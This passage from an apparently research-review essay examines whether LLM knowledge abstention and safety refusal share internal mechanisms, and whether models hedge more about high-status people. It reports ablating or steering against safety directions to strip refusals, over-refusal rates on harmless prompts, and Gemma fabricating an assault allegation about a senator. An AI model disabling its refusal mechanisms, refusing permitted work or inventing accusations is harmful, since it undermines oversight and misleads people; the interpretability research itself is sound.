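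It isn't clear how many of the 213 sets have this flaw, but Son and colleagues had a language model write the controls, and their instructions to it recommended public institutions for both types. They also checked whether shared wording could explain the similarity, and found that the controls were more alike than the refused prompts at every layer. That makes shared wording an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the flaw, because controls that both name institutions should be more alike.

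Recognition also varies along with the reason for declining. The knowledge prompts name invented things, and their controls name widely known ones, so recognition changes sharply between Carter and the Library of Congress. The safety prompts name real or realistic targets, but the model probably has no information about either Sarah Johnson or the management office of her building, so recognition changes little between them. A difference between the two directions could therefore reflect recognition instead of the reason for declining.

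Son and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from controls. A probe trained on safety prompts correctly classified about 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, roughly matching its accuracy on safety prompts. A probe trained on knowledge prompts correctly classified about 95% or 96% of those, but only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that safety refusal relies more on a component common to both kinds of refusal, while abstaining for lack of knowledge depends more on a separate assessment of whether the model can answer.

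A toy example with invented numbers shows how recognition could produce the same pattern. Let one dimension track declining and another track unfamiliarity. Suppose the refused knowledge prompts differ from their controls by (3, 2.5), and the refused safety prompts differ from theirs by (3, 0). The cosine is then

3 / √(3² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.77.

Suppose the variance within each group is 2.5 along the first dimension (declining) and 0.5 along the second (unfamiliarity). Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best probe's weights. The knowledge probe's weights are (1.2, 5), so it relies mostly on unfamiliarity. The safety probe's are (1.2, 0), so it can only use declining. If the values follow a bell curve, the safety probe is right about 83% of the time on both types of prompt, while the knowledge probe is right on about 98% of the knowledge prompts and at most 67% of the safety prompts.

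In this example, both types of refusal depend equally on declining. The asymmetry arises only because unfamiliarity is an easy cue that the safety prompts lack. So the probe results don't show that real models rely on the shared component more for safety refusals.

Itai and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Only the name changes within each of their knowledge pairs, and only the requested action changes within each safety pair, for example from picking a lock to drafting a weekly meal plan. The two types of pair have little in common besides the need to decline, so their cosine of 0.19 is less likely to partly reflect an irrelevant similarity.

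But the cosine could be too low. Suppose each direction consists of a common part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2, such as (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is 1/5 = 0.2, even if only the common part affects the reply. The knowledge direction from these pairs surely includes some difference between invented and real titles, and the safety direction surely includes some difference between burglary and meal planning.

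Results from Gemma 3 12B give some evidence that a large overlap can be real. Lim and colleagues found their highest cosine, 0.68, in this model, close to the 0.72 that Son and colleagues reported. Lim and colleagues' abstention prompts were not based on invented names and had no matched safety prompts, so they are unlikely to have the same flaws. The two studies agree less on Qwen3.5 9B, where Son and colleagues found 0.78 and Lim and colleagues found less than 0.68.

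The cosines between refusal directions can also be higher because the directions were computed from the same harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues used one pool of harmless prompts for ten of their eleven directions. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0, and the average for the harmless pool is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the pool's average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Most of the pairs they compared had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. A typical value of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism, though the example doesn't show that the overlap is an artefact, because real averages aren't at right angles.

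### Committing first and explaining later

Son and colleagues propose that a model declines in two stages, which they call commit-then-specify. The model first commits to declining, through a component shared by abstention and safety refusal. Later layers then specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

To look for the second stage, they isolated the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that doesn't overlap with the safety direction, and measured how far each type of prompt differed from its controls along it. Both types stayed near zero through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers. The separation was still concentrated in late layers when they took the reference direction from earlier layers.

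The common direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "sure" and "certainly" less likely. The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separated words such as "presently", on the knowledge side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side.

Good evidence suggests that a model's decision to decline can be separate from the reason it gives. Joad and colleagues steered models with directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests with missing details, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, each direction made the model decline at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions acted almost like a single control for how often the model declines.

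The reasons given for refusing varied with the steering direction. When steered with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma always cited things an AI can't do. With the direction for missing details, it mostly said that the request was unclear. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, one steered model said it couldn't understand the question. So a claim of confusion or ignorance doesn't prove that the model lacked knowledge.

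Lim and colleagues found a similar split. Steering with their abstention direction produced replies that cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise in 87% to 96% of cases, while steering with the safety direction produced replies that cited safety in at least 96%. The split is less clear in some models. In Llama 3 8B, safety was the most common reason even when Joad and colleagues steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

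The near-identical refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect. Joad and colleagues chose steering strengths that made the models refuse nearly everything, so the rates couldn't differ much between directions. In Qwen 7B, however, the direction for missing details produced refusals on only about half of the prompts.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of latents that were active across all the kinds of refusal, and a longer list specific to one or a few. Some of the shared latents had a meaning related to harm on one set of prompts and to the model's abilities on another. This fits the idea that refusals for different reasons share a common component. However, none of the eleven categories was about names the model doesn't know, so the study doesn't show that abstaining for lack of knowledge uses the same core.

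The order of the two stages is less certain. The asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, so some information about the type of request is available long before the supposed second stage. In the further-trained copies of Llama and Qwen, the attention heads that contributed most to the common direction were in the last fifth of the network, well after the layers where the two directions were most alike. Part of the sharp separation in the late-layer test could also come from residual stream vectors growing longer with depth, because Son and colleagues didn't correct for vector length.

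In Nguyen and colleagues' measurements, the margins favoured answering until late in the network even when the model correctly abstained, which also doesn't fit easily with an early commitment to abstain. Their method could miss an early commitment that acts only through later layers. Even so, similar directions in an early layer don't show that the model has decided anything at that point. They could equally reflect a judgment that something about the request is unusual.

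### Does changing one behaviour change the other?

A high cosine similarity between two directions suggests a common cause but doesn't prove it. If the overlap consists of the difference between people and institutions, later layers may not use it to determine whether the model declines. Directions at right angles can still interact. Intervening on one direction and measuring the other behaviour tests the connection more directly.

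Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98% to 16%, but abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the safety direction to abstain. The opposite test is less informative because removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect. This was despite a probe being able to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge prompt perfectly.

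Joad and colleagues found a weaker version of the same separation. Removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

Itai and colleagues got a different result by steering Qwen3-4B against its safety direction. They asked who plays Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the film *When We First Met*. Before the intervention, the model wrote that it didn't recall a character by that name. Under the intervention, it answered that the part was played by Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist either. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Let me verify" and then repeated the claim.

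That is a single reply, but intervening on the safety direction also changed how often the model abstained on other knowledge questions, and intervening on the knowledge direction changed safety refusals. A direction for ambiguous questions affected knowledge abstention but not safety refusal. Random directions had no clear effect on any of them. The cosines in this model roughly matched the pattern, with the ambiguity direction having a cosine of 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the safety direction.

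Lim and colleagues ran the reverse test on three larger models. Weakening the abstention direction, which they had computed only from harmless questions, also made every model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect. The size of the effect didn't follow the cosines between the abstention and refusal directions. When they removed the overlap between these two directions, the effect shrank in two models but didn't disappear. It hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B, so something other than the overlap must connect the two behaviours in that model.

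Aaliyan found that abstention and safety refusal were independent in Llama 3.1 8B, while Lim and colleagues found a connection between them in the same model. These results are compatible, partly because the studies tested opposite influences. Aaliyan tested whether abstention needs the safety direction, and Lim and colleagues tested whether safety refusal persists under intervention on the abstention direction. Abstention could work without the safety direction even if safety refusal depends on the abstention direction.

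The other reason is that removing a direction sets its signal to zero, while pushing against it can make the signal negative. Suppose a model has one signal for unfamiliarity and another for moral objection, at right angles to each other, and declines to answer when their sum is above 0.5. A harmless question about an invented name scores 1 for unfamiliarity and 0 for objection. Removing the objection signal changes neither score, so the model still declines. Pushing against that signal by 1 lowers the objection score to −1 and the sum to 0, so the model invents an answer.

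This toy model reproduces both Aaliyan's result and the invented actress example with a cosine of zero between the two signals. The signals are separate, but both affect the model's decision whether to decline. The toy model also suggests why cosines predict so little, since they compare the signals but don't show how later layers combine them.

The connection may arise only because a strong push against either direction creates a general pressure to comply, which ordinary prompts never produce. Lim and colleagues found that steering with their abstention direction also made models withhold answers in open-ended conversation, so the direction may represent a broad tendency to hold back rather than abstention specifically.

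When choosing their training method, Son and colleagues trained some copies of each model only for safety and others only for knowledge abstention. Safety training made all three models decline more questions on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. The share rose from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma. Abstention training made Llama and Qwen refuse more of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in XSTest. Llama's rate rose from 26% to 60% and Qwen's from 35% to 55%, but Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%.

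*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) distinguishes over-refusal, the refusal of safe prompts, from justified refusal. The distinction matters because the safety training made Llama and Qwen refuse fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts but decline more trivia questions. Changing a single threshold for declining would have moved both rates in the same direction. The training may also have damaged the models' recall, since their scores on a general-knowledge test fell, and a model that remembers less has more reason to abstain. The results show that training for one behaviour can affect the other, but they are only weak evidence for a common route.

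The evidence favours partly separate signals for lack of knowledge and moral objection, both of which can influence a common decision to decline. The evidence for a common final stage is stronger than for a common early one, but neither cosine similarity nor strong steering can show how much the signals interact on ordinary prompts. None of these studies appears to have included the installation, removal and rescue tests that Che and Li used for recognition.

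A better-matched set of prompts could at least separate recognition from the reason for declining. Researchers could ask for the birth dates and private phone numbers of both LeBron James and Wilson Brown. The two phone number requests raise the same privacy concern but differ in whether the model recognizes the person. Researchers could then copy the recognition signal from one phone number request to the other, at a strength that occurs naturally. If this changed how often the model cited privacy or declined at all, recognition would measurably influence safety refusal.

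## What is known about moral caution that depends on who is judged

Suppose a city mayor and a plumber with no public role each forge a signature on a planning application, and a user asks a model for a moral verdict on each of them. Status-dependent moral caution means that the model hedges or refuses more often about the same conduct when the person judged has higher status. Status here means public standing, such as holding office. If a guarded reply is one that hedges or refuses on moral grounds, the size of the effect is

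gap = share of guarded replies about the high-status person − share of guarded replies about the low-status person.

If 40 of a model's 100 replies about a mayor are guarded and 15 of its 100 replies about a plumber are, the gap is 25 percentage points. Knowledge abstention, such as saying there is no record of the plumber, doesn't count as guarded because it would shrink the gap or even reverse it.

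A model that judges two people differently for the same act isn't necessarily biased, because holding public office can be morally relevant. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a social role can affect both responsibility and blame, even when the person didn't directly intend the harm. A mayor who forges a planning document also abuses a public trust, which a plumber who does the same does not. That is a reason to judge the mayor more harshly, but not more cautiously. Severity and caution can vary independently, so an experiment has to score them separately.

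### Judging an act and labelling a person

A model that ignored status entirely could still answer firmly when asked whether it was wrong of the mayor to forge a signature, and hedge when asked whether the mayor is evil. The second question is about the person rather than the act, and one forged signature is hardly enough to answer it.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* bases its tests on psychological theories of blame, which distinguish between causing a harm, being responsible for it and deserving blame for it. An excuse can reduce blame without removing responsibility. A model could therefore say plainly that a president is responsible for a failed policy and become guarded only when the user asks about blame or character.

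Some experiments have models judge people who are described only by their acts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) gives a model two unnamed people, each described by one or more past actions, and requires it to choose the morally better one. When a famous person is named, the model can also use what it has learned about that person, so comparing a named president with an unnamed plumber changes the evidence as well as the status.

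### Five properties that often coincide

A model's caution about a person could depend on recognition, fame or office, and also on whether the person is alive or politically controversial. A sitting US president has all five properties, while an invented dentist has at most one, since a model will presumably treat him as alive. If a model is more guarded about the president, any of the other four could be the reason. Each pair of properties can come apart, however:

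| Pair | Hard case |
|---|---|
| Recognition and fame | A singer had her first hit after the model's training data ended. She is famous, but the model doesn't recognise her. |
| Recognition and office | A village mayor appears online only in a list of election results. He holds office, but the model can recall almost nothing about him. |
| Recognition and being alive | A model with training data up to October 2023 recognises Jimmy Carter but has no information about his death in December 2024. |
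| Recognition and controversy | A school librarian is at the centre of a local fight over banned books. She is controversial, but the model doesn't recognise her. |
| Fame and office | The presidency of Switzerland changes hands every year, and few people abroad can name the holder. |
| Fame and being alive | Vincent van Gogh became famous only after his death. |
| Fame and controversy | Neil Armstrong is famous, but few people disagree about him along political lines. |
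| Office and being alive | Kim Il-sung died in 1994, and North Korea's constitution of 1998 made him its eternal president. |
| Office and controversy | Greta Thunberg divides opinion but has never held public office. |
| Being alive and controversy | Christopher Columbus died in 1506, and cities still argue over his statues. |

Carter is an awkward case for experimenters because any extra caution about living people would depend on whether the model treats him as alive. The date of death therefore has to fall well before the model's training data ends.

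### The person judged and the person asking

Models' moral verdicts also depend on who the user seems to be, an effect that is easy to confuse with that of the judged person's status. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 short conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each one, the user discussed work in one of 20 professions without taking a moral position, then asked for a rating from 0 to 100 of how wrong an act such as cheating was, without attributing the act to anyone in particular.

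The user's profession changed the ratings of every act in both models. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average rating of breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the professions with the most lenient and the harshest ratings. Ratings of killing varied less in Gemini, where almost all were close to 100. A test of status could likewise miss differences if it used only extreme crimes.

Refusals also vary with the user. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), prompts about political topics came with a short biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts overall and 25.5% when the biography suggested the user was conservative. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% overall. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) put a persona in the prompt and also found large variation in needless refusals. These averaged 14.68% when the task was to judge offensiveness and 1.37% when it was plain logical inference.

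When users ask about themselves, the status of the person judged and the identity of the user change together, as in "I'm a mayor and I forged a signature. Am I evil?" A comparison that separates the two factors would have an anonymous user ask about somebody else.

### Measuring a hedge

*Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?* (Javed, Kay and colleagues, 2025) contains the most useful definition of hedging for this purpose. The researchers asked Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o questions such as "Should Kurds have the right to own property?" They combined 15 rights with 17 national and ethnic groups and asked each question five times, for 1,275 replies per model.

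A judge model scored two things in each reply:

- non-affirmation, which means that the reply doesn't clearly affirm the right;
- hedging, which means that the reply refers to an opposing point of view.

A reply can hedge and still affirm, for instance by saying that Kurds should have the right but that some people disagree. If the judge found several perspectives in a reply, it also had to choose a category. Three categories count as hedging: the reply gives an opposing view equal weight, plays it down, or only implies it. A reply doesn't count as hedging if it mentions an opposing view to refute it or only adds legal background. These extra categories reduced the number of replies that the judge wrongly counted as hedges.

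The models hedged in 8% to 19% of replies and failed to affirm the right in 2% to 9%. To compare groups, Javed and colleagues subtracted the average rate across all groups from each group's own rate. If a model hedges in 30% of replies about one group and 12% on average, that group's score is +18 percentage points. The three models tended to hedge more about the same groups, and their hedging scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.85.

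War alone doesn't explain which groups the models hedged about most. All three models hedged less than average about Ukrainians but often hedged about Americans and Chinese, whom the researchers had chosen for the size of their countries' economies. The models surely recognise all 17 groups, so recognition can't explain much of the difference. The results are good evidence that how much models hedge can depend on whom a question is about, but they concern the rights of groups, not the conduct of individuals.

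The method requires each question to have an expected answer, and questions about human rights have one because those rights belong to everyone. "Is LeBron James evil?" has no expected answer, so some hedging may be appropriate. An experimenter can get closer to the human-rights case by describing conduct that is plainly wrong and asking whether it was wrong. The judge can then apply the same two scores to answers about a mayor and a plumber.

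The format of the question matters at least as much as the scoring. Fourie and colleagues told the models to reply with a number only, and 99.2% of the replies were clean numbers. Only 44 replies were hedged and 58 were refusals, mostly about more contestable acts such as breaking the law. When a hedged reply still contained a rating, it was usually lower than the clean ratings for the same model, profession and act, so discarding hedged replies would have made the models look slightly harsher than they were.

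A rating scale can also get a model to judge a living head of state. In pilot tests for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin's leadership on a seven-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". But a scale doesn't guarantee an answer. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Gemini 1.0 Pro consistently refused to predict how favourably the public viewed Kamala Harris, even though the task requires no moral judgment.

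### A record on OpenAI's forum

The closest test of whether moral caution depends on who is judged is *Observed Output Variation in Moral Language Under Identical Prompts (Behavior Record)*, which a user called Forge Labs posted on OpenAI's public developer forum. It is also among the weakest evidence. OpenAI had no part in the work. The user first reported that the model readily used absolute terms such as "evil" for dead historical figures but refused to use them for living political leaders.

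The user then ran further tests, changing one thing at a time and starting a new session for each prompt, and got a more moderate result. Verdicts on explicitly harmful acts stayed about the same whoever had committed them. The model gradually became more restrained in using labels such as "evil" as the person became more recognisable or had a more public role. Naming the person, making them a living person or giving them public office did not by itself cause a refusal.

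That last finding leaves open whether these factors cause refusals in combination. Suppose each of the three adds 1 to a model's caution, and the model refuses when its caution reaches 3. Then all three together cause a refusal, even though no single factor does.

One person designed the tests, interpreted the replies and posted the findings, which nobody seems to have replicated. The posts describe patterns but give no rates, so they don't show how often the model would have answered differently on a second attempt. According to the summary, the language varied with "speaker category". A planned follow-up would compare an anonymous user's question "Does this make me a good person?" with questions about public officials, which would change who is asking as well as who is judged.

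Two other planned tests would be more informative. The first applies positive labels such as "good" to the same people. If a model is as cautious about praise as about condemnation, it probably avoids labelling prominent people in general. Caution only about "evil" would suggest that it avoids accusations specifically. The second test varies both whether a person is alive and whether the prompt names them, which could help separate the effect of being alive from that of being recognisable.

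### Refusals about political figures

Larger studies show that refusals depend on which public figure a prompt names, but their prompts rarely ask for a moral verdict. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed replies to the prompt "Tell me about", followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They tested 14 model set-ups from US, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli developers, using prompts in up to six languages. Of 156,486 replies, 3.3% (about 5,200) were refusals and 8.8% (about 13,800) were hallucinations, meaning they didn't match the person's Wikipedia page.

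Refusal rates differed by model and by the figure's country of birth. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often for people born in Russia. Gemini with its default safety filters had the highest refusal rate of the Western models, and refused most often for people from the United States and other developed countries.

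Some of these refusals have nothing to do with caution. Noels and colleagues note that the judge sometimes counted a reply as a refusal because the model said it didn't know the person. In one example, the prompt misspelt the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, and Mistral replied that it worked only from its training data. Gemini replied that Michael Collins could be an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the judge marked that as a refusal too.

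Noels and colleagues add that even when a model doesn't know who someone is, saying so could involve caution, since the model could have made up a description instead. This is possible, but a model that was simply reporting that it didn't know the person would give the same replies. They could have separated the two explanations by first checking which of the 2,371 people each model could recall facts about.

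Models can also avoid a subject by leaving it out of their answers. Noels and colleagues looked for accusations that at least 80% of the models mentioned and counted how often each model omitted them. GPT-4o omitted such an accusation for 9% of the 310 figures from developed countries other than the United States whom the models generally linked to a crime. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model from Baidu, rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out information. However, its replies were among the shortest, and shorter replies omit more information of every kind.

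This is weak evidence on whether moral caution depends on the status of the person judged. Everyone in the sample was prominent enough to have a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so there is no low-status group for comparison. The prompt also doesn't hold conduct constant across people.

An earlier comparison suggests that recognition can't fully explain such refusals. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared prompts in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and prompts about Putin's government with ones about the Russian opposition and about US and Ukrainian politicians. It found that Google's Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when the answer was available through Google Search. Bard surely had plenty of Russian text about Putin, so these refusals are unlikely to reflect a failure to recognise him.

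### Studies that change only a name

Changing a name while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed is a much better test. The closest published examples involve places instead of people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Matched prompts differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. They were set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place, and the models refused at these rates:

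| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Chinese models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse when the same request concerned China. One of them, Kimi, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

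Recognising the place seems to have had little effect. Washington and Atlanta are far more familiar than the fictional cities, yet refusal rates for the two groups were within five points of each other. The control isn't perfect, because two of the fictional names, Kingsport and Fairhaven, also belong to real American towns. Even so, the gap between China and the other settings is much too large for familiarity to explain.

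When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected the request without refusing it in 23% of their political replies, compared with 2% in English. The gap in explicit refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 points. Counting deflections as well made the gap in Chinese larger, but it was still smaller than in English. A study of moral caution that counted only refusals could likewise underestimate how much a model's caution depends on who is judged.

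This is strong evidence that changing only the name in a prompt can affect how often a model refuses. But the prompts are requests for help, not for a judgment, and none is about a particular person.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to moral judgment. It asked seven open models to classify hypothetical violations of international law, rate their severity and argue for each side. Each scenario had two versions, with the attacker and the target swapped. Some pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The controls were pairs without a notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and invented pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

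A judge model scored the difference between the two replies from 0 (no difference) to 3 on each of wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility, for a maximum total of 15. All seven models treated contested pairs less evenly than the controls. The difference in average score ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. In some models, much of the unevenness came from replies that refused the task or disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries.

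France and Germany are as familiar to a model as Russia and Ukraine, so the contrast between the two pairs suggests that controversy matters in addition to recognition. A similar test could compare politicians who are contested with equally well-known ones who are not, and with invented ones.

However, the score measures unequal treatment within a pair, not caution. If a model hedged heavily about both Russia and Ukraine and answered plainly about both France and Germany, both pairs could score 0. To detect moral caution that depends on status, Abboud and colleagues would need to compare how much models hedge on each type of pair.

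A test can also vary prestige without using a recognisable name, which removes recognition from the comparison. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Sierra Liu, 2026) described a person who systematically stole from patients, changed only whether that person was a doctor or a receptionist, and asked five models for a verdict and a sentence in years. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist. The other three models with usable answers gave the doctor between about three months less and two months more. Humans in an earlier study gave the more prestigious defendant about eight months more.

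DeepSeek was harsher on the doctor, the higher-status defendant, while the other models hardly distinguished between the two defendants. With ten usable answers per condition, small differences could easily be due to chance. The doctor's longer sentence also may not reflect prestige, since stealing from patients is arguably a worse breach of trust when a doctor does it.

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no usable answer for either the doctor or the receptionist in up to 30 attempts each. Unusable answers included refusals, blocked replies and replies without a number. This looks like general caution about sentencing people, with no sign that it depends on status, though no difference could appear in a model that always declines. Liu excluded unusable answers from the averages for all the models, so the results provide a lot of evidence about severity but little about caution.

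No published study seems to have described the same wrongdoing, changed only the name or office of the person responsible, and measured how much a language model hedged or refused.

### Verdicts that change with the facts

Using real celebrities creates a further problem, because the model's judgment depends on the information it has about them. In *Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro (2025) had GPT-4o sort 22 celebrities into four categories. One was "not particularly evil", and the other three divided the people it labeled evil into those who had done something illegal, those who had done something legal but unethical, and those who were merely unpopular.

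GPT-4o's answers matched the researchers' own labels for 14 of the 22 people when it answered from its training alone, and for 21 when it was also given summaries of recent web pages about each person. With the summaries, its answer for Sean Combs and Justin Timberlake changed from "not particularly evil" to "illegal". All eight of its original errors concerned scandals that became public after October 2023, when its training data ended.

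GPT-4o labeled living celebrities when it was forced to choose, so fame alone doesn't stop it from giving a moral verdict. But the instructions left little room for hedging, and the study included no obscure people for comparison. The study therefore doesn't test whether GPT-4o would be more guarded about a celebrity in an open conversation.

GPT-4o could recall a lot about Timberlake but had no information about his 2024 arrest, so an experiment has to state the conduct in the prompt. Even then, the answer may also depend on what the model has learned about a famous person, such as donations to charity or earlier scandals. It has no such information about an invented person. A more qualified answer about the celebrity could therefore reflect this extra information rather than status.

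### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Language models can falsely accuse even prominent people. In autumn 2025, Google's Gemma answered a question about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, by inventing an allegation of sexual assault, as Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*. The model also supplied links to news articles that didn't exist, according to her office's statement *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

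Google then withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept the model available to programmers through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). In a post quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said it withdrew the model because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions in AI Studio, a use Google had never intended.

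Blackburn is alive, well known, politically controversial and in high office, yet Gemma fabricated a serious accusation against her. These properties therefore don't always make models more guarded, though a model could still be more guarded about senators on average. The question put to Gemma was also about alleged facts, whereas the restraint in the forum record was mainly in labels for a person's character.

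Gemma may have recognised Blackburn's name and started to answer without having any facts about an allegation, as with Claude and Andrej Karpathy's supposed paper. Nobody seems to have traced how the model produced the reply, so this is a guess. If it is correct, recognition made Gemma less guarded about a prominent person, which is the opposite of status-dependent moral caution.

Blackburn gave a political explanation in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), another statement from her office, accusing Google of a history of smearing conservatives. Testing that explanation would require asking the same model the same question many times about senators from both parties and about invented people who hold no office.

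## The argument from name recognition to moral caution, premise by premise

If a model is more guarded about a senator than about a plumber who did the same thing, part of the reason might be that it recognises the senator's name. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models register whether they recognise a name.
2. Recognition influences whether they decline to answer.
3. Knowledge abstention and moral caution share later machinery.
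4. Moral caution rises with the status of the person judged.
5. So recognition helps to produce the extra caution.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, even if all four premises are true. Premises 1 to 3 describe how recognition could affect moral caution, but the extra caution about senators could have another cause. Also, premise 4 is about status, while premises 1 and 2 are about recognition, and a model doesn't always recognize a high-status person. The argument is therefore an inference to the most likely explanation, and its strength depends partly on how good the competing explanations are.

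### How good are the premises?

Premise 1 has strong support, as long as "recognise" doesn't mean "register as famous". Odd spelling probably explains some of the difference that probes find between familiar and unfamiliar names, but not all of it.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "influences" means. Strongly steering the recognition signals clearly changes how often models decline factual questions, but the two best-known latents had little effect at ordinary strength. A defender can reply that two latents are a small part of recognition, and that broader directions did better in some of Che and Li's tests. I think the premise is fairly well supported for factual questions, but nobody seems to have tested it on moral ones.

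Premise 3 is much weaker. The evidence for a shared mechanism is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns safety refusals, but moral caution often takes the form of hedging. A model that hedges has already started to answer, so a mechanism that only determines whether it answers can't explain what it writes next. The best reply is that the mechanism may be broader. When Lim and colleagues steered models with their abstention direction, the models also withheld answers in open-ended conversation. Hedging could be a mild effect of the same tendency to hold back, but there is hardly any evidence from hedged moral judgments to support this.

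Premise 4 has the weakest support, which comes mainly from one user's forum posts. Changing only the place names in a request greatly changed how often Chinese models refused, so what models refuse can depend on whom or what a prompt concerns. That makes an effect of status more believable, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### The problem of sign

The argument has a further problem that better evidence for each premise wouldn't solve. Recognition makes a model less likely to decline factual questions, but in the forum record, restraint increases as the person becomes more recognisable. If one mechanism controlled both behaviours, and recognition could only make the model more willing to answer, the model should judge famous people more freely than obscure ones.

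The toy version of Claude's circuit makes this concrete. As recognition (K) rose from 0 for the invented Michael Batkin to 5 for Michael Jordan, the strength of the "can't answer" features (C) fell from 5 to 0. Now suppose that moral caution M depends on the same features:

M = m + aC,

where m is the caution that the question would cause about anyone, and a is how strongly the "can't answer" features add to it. With any positive a, the model is most guarded about Batkin and least guarded about Jordan. A negative a would reverse the order, but then the features that promote "I don't know" would make the model more willing to judge. That is hardly what premise 3 means by shared machinery.

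Someone could add a second effect of recognition, with the opposite sign:

M = m + aC + bK.

From Batkin to Jordan, the first effect lowers caution by 5a and the second raises it by 5b, so fame increases caution only if b is greater than a. With a = 1 and b = 2, caution is m + 5 for Batkin and m + 10 for Jordan. Caution rises with fame, as the argument requires, but only because of b. The shared machinery reduces the increase, which would be 10 instead of 5 if a were 0.

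So premises 2 and 3, taken together in their simplest form, count against the conclusion. The stronger the link between moral caution and abstaining for lack of knowledge, the harder it is to explain why a model would be more careful about people it recognises.

### Retrieving who the person is

A better way to repair the argument is to drop the assumption that a single gate controls both factual abstention and moral caution. Recognizing a name might let the model retrieve attributes of the person, such as that she is a living, controversial politician. Those attributes might then activate other features that make the reply more guarded. Recognition could therefore lower abstention on factual questions and raise caution on moral ones, because different parts of the model would produce the two effects.

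Parts of this argument are well supported. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B copy facts about a person towards the answer, and they attend more to known names. Features that describe a request can also act on features that promote refusal. Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of latents for harm and refusal in two chat models, and reducing the activity of the harm latents weakened the refusal latents. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random latents. A feature for "living politician" could promote hedging in the same way, though nobody seems to have found one that does.

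The repair solves the problem of sign, but it removes knowledge abstention from the argument. Premise 3 therefore drops out, along with the research on whether the two kinds of refusal are alike. The argument instead relies on a new premise, that certain attributes of a person make models more guarded, and there is little direct evidence for it.

The conclusion also becomes less interesting, because recognition would contribute to moral caution only in the way it contributes to everything a model writes about a person, including that LeBron James plays basketball. Recognition might not even be necessary for the caution. A prompt can state that Wilson Brown is a sitting senator. If the model then becomes as guarded about him as about a real senator, its caution depends on his being described as a senator rather than on a familiar name.

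The published recognition latents may also contribute little to this retrieval. When Che and Li tested abbreviated names, copying the known-entity latent's ordinary value did not improve recall.

### Two questions about Wilson Brown

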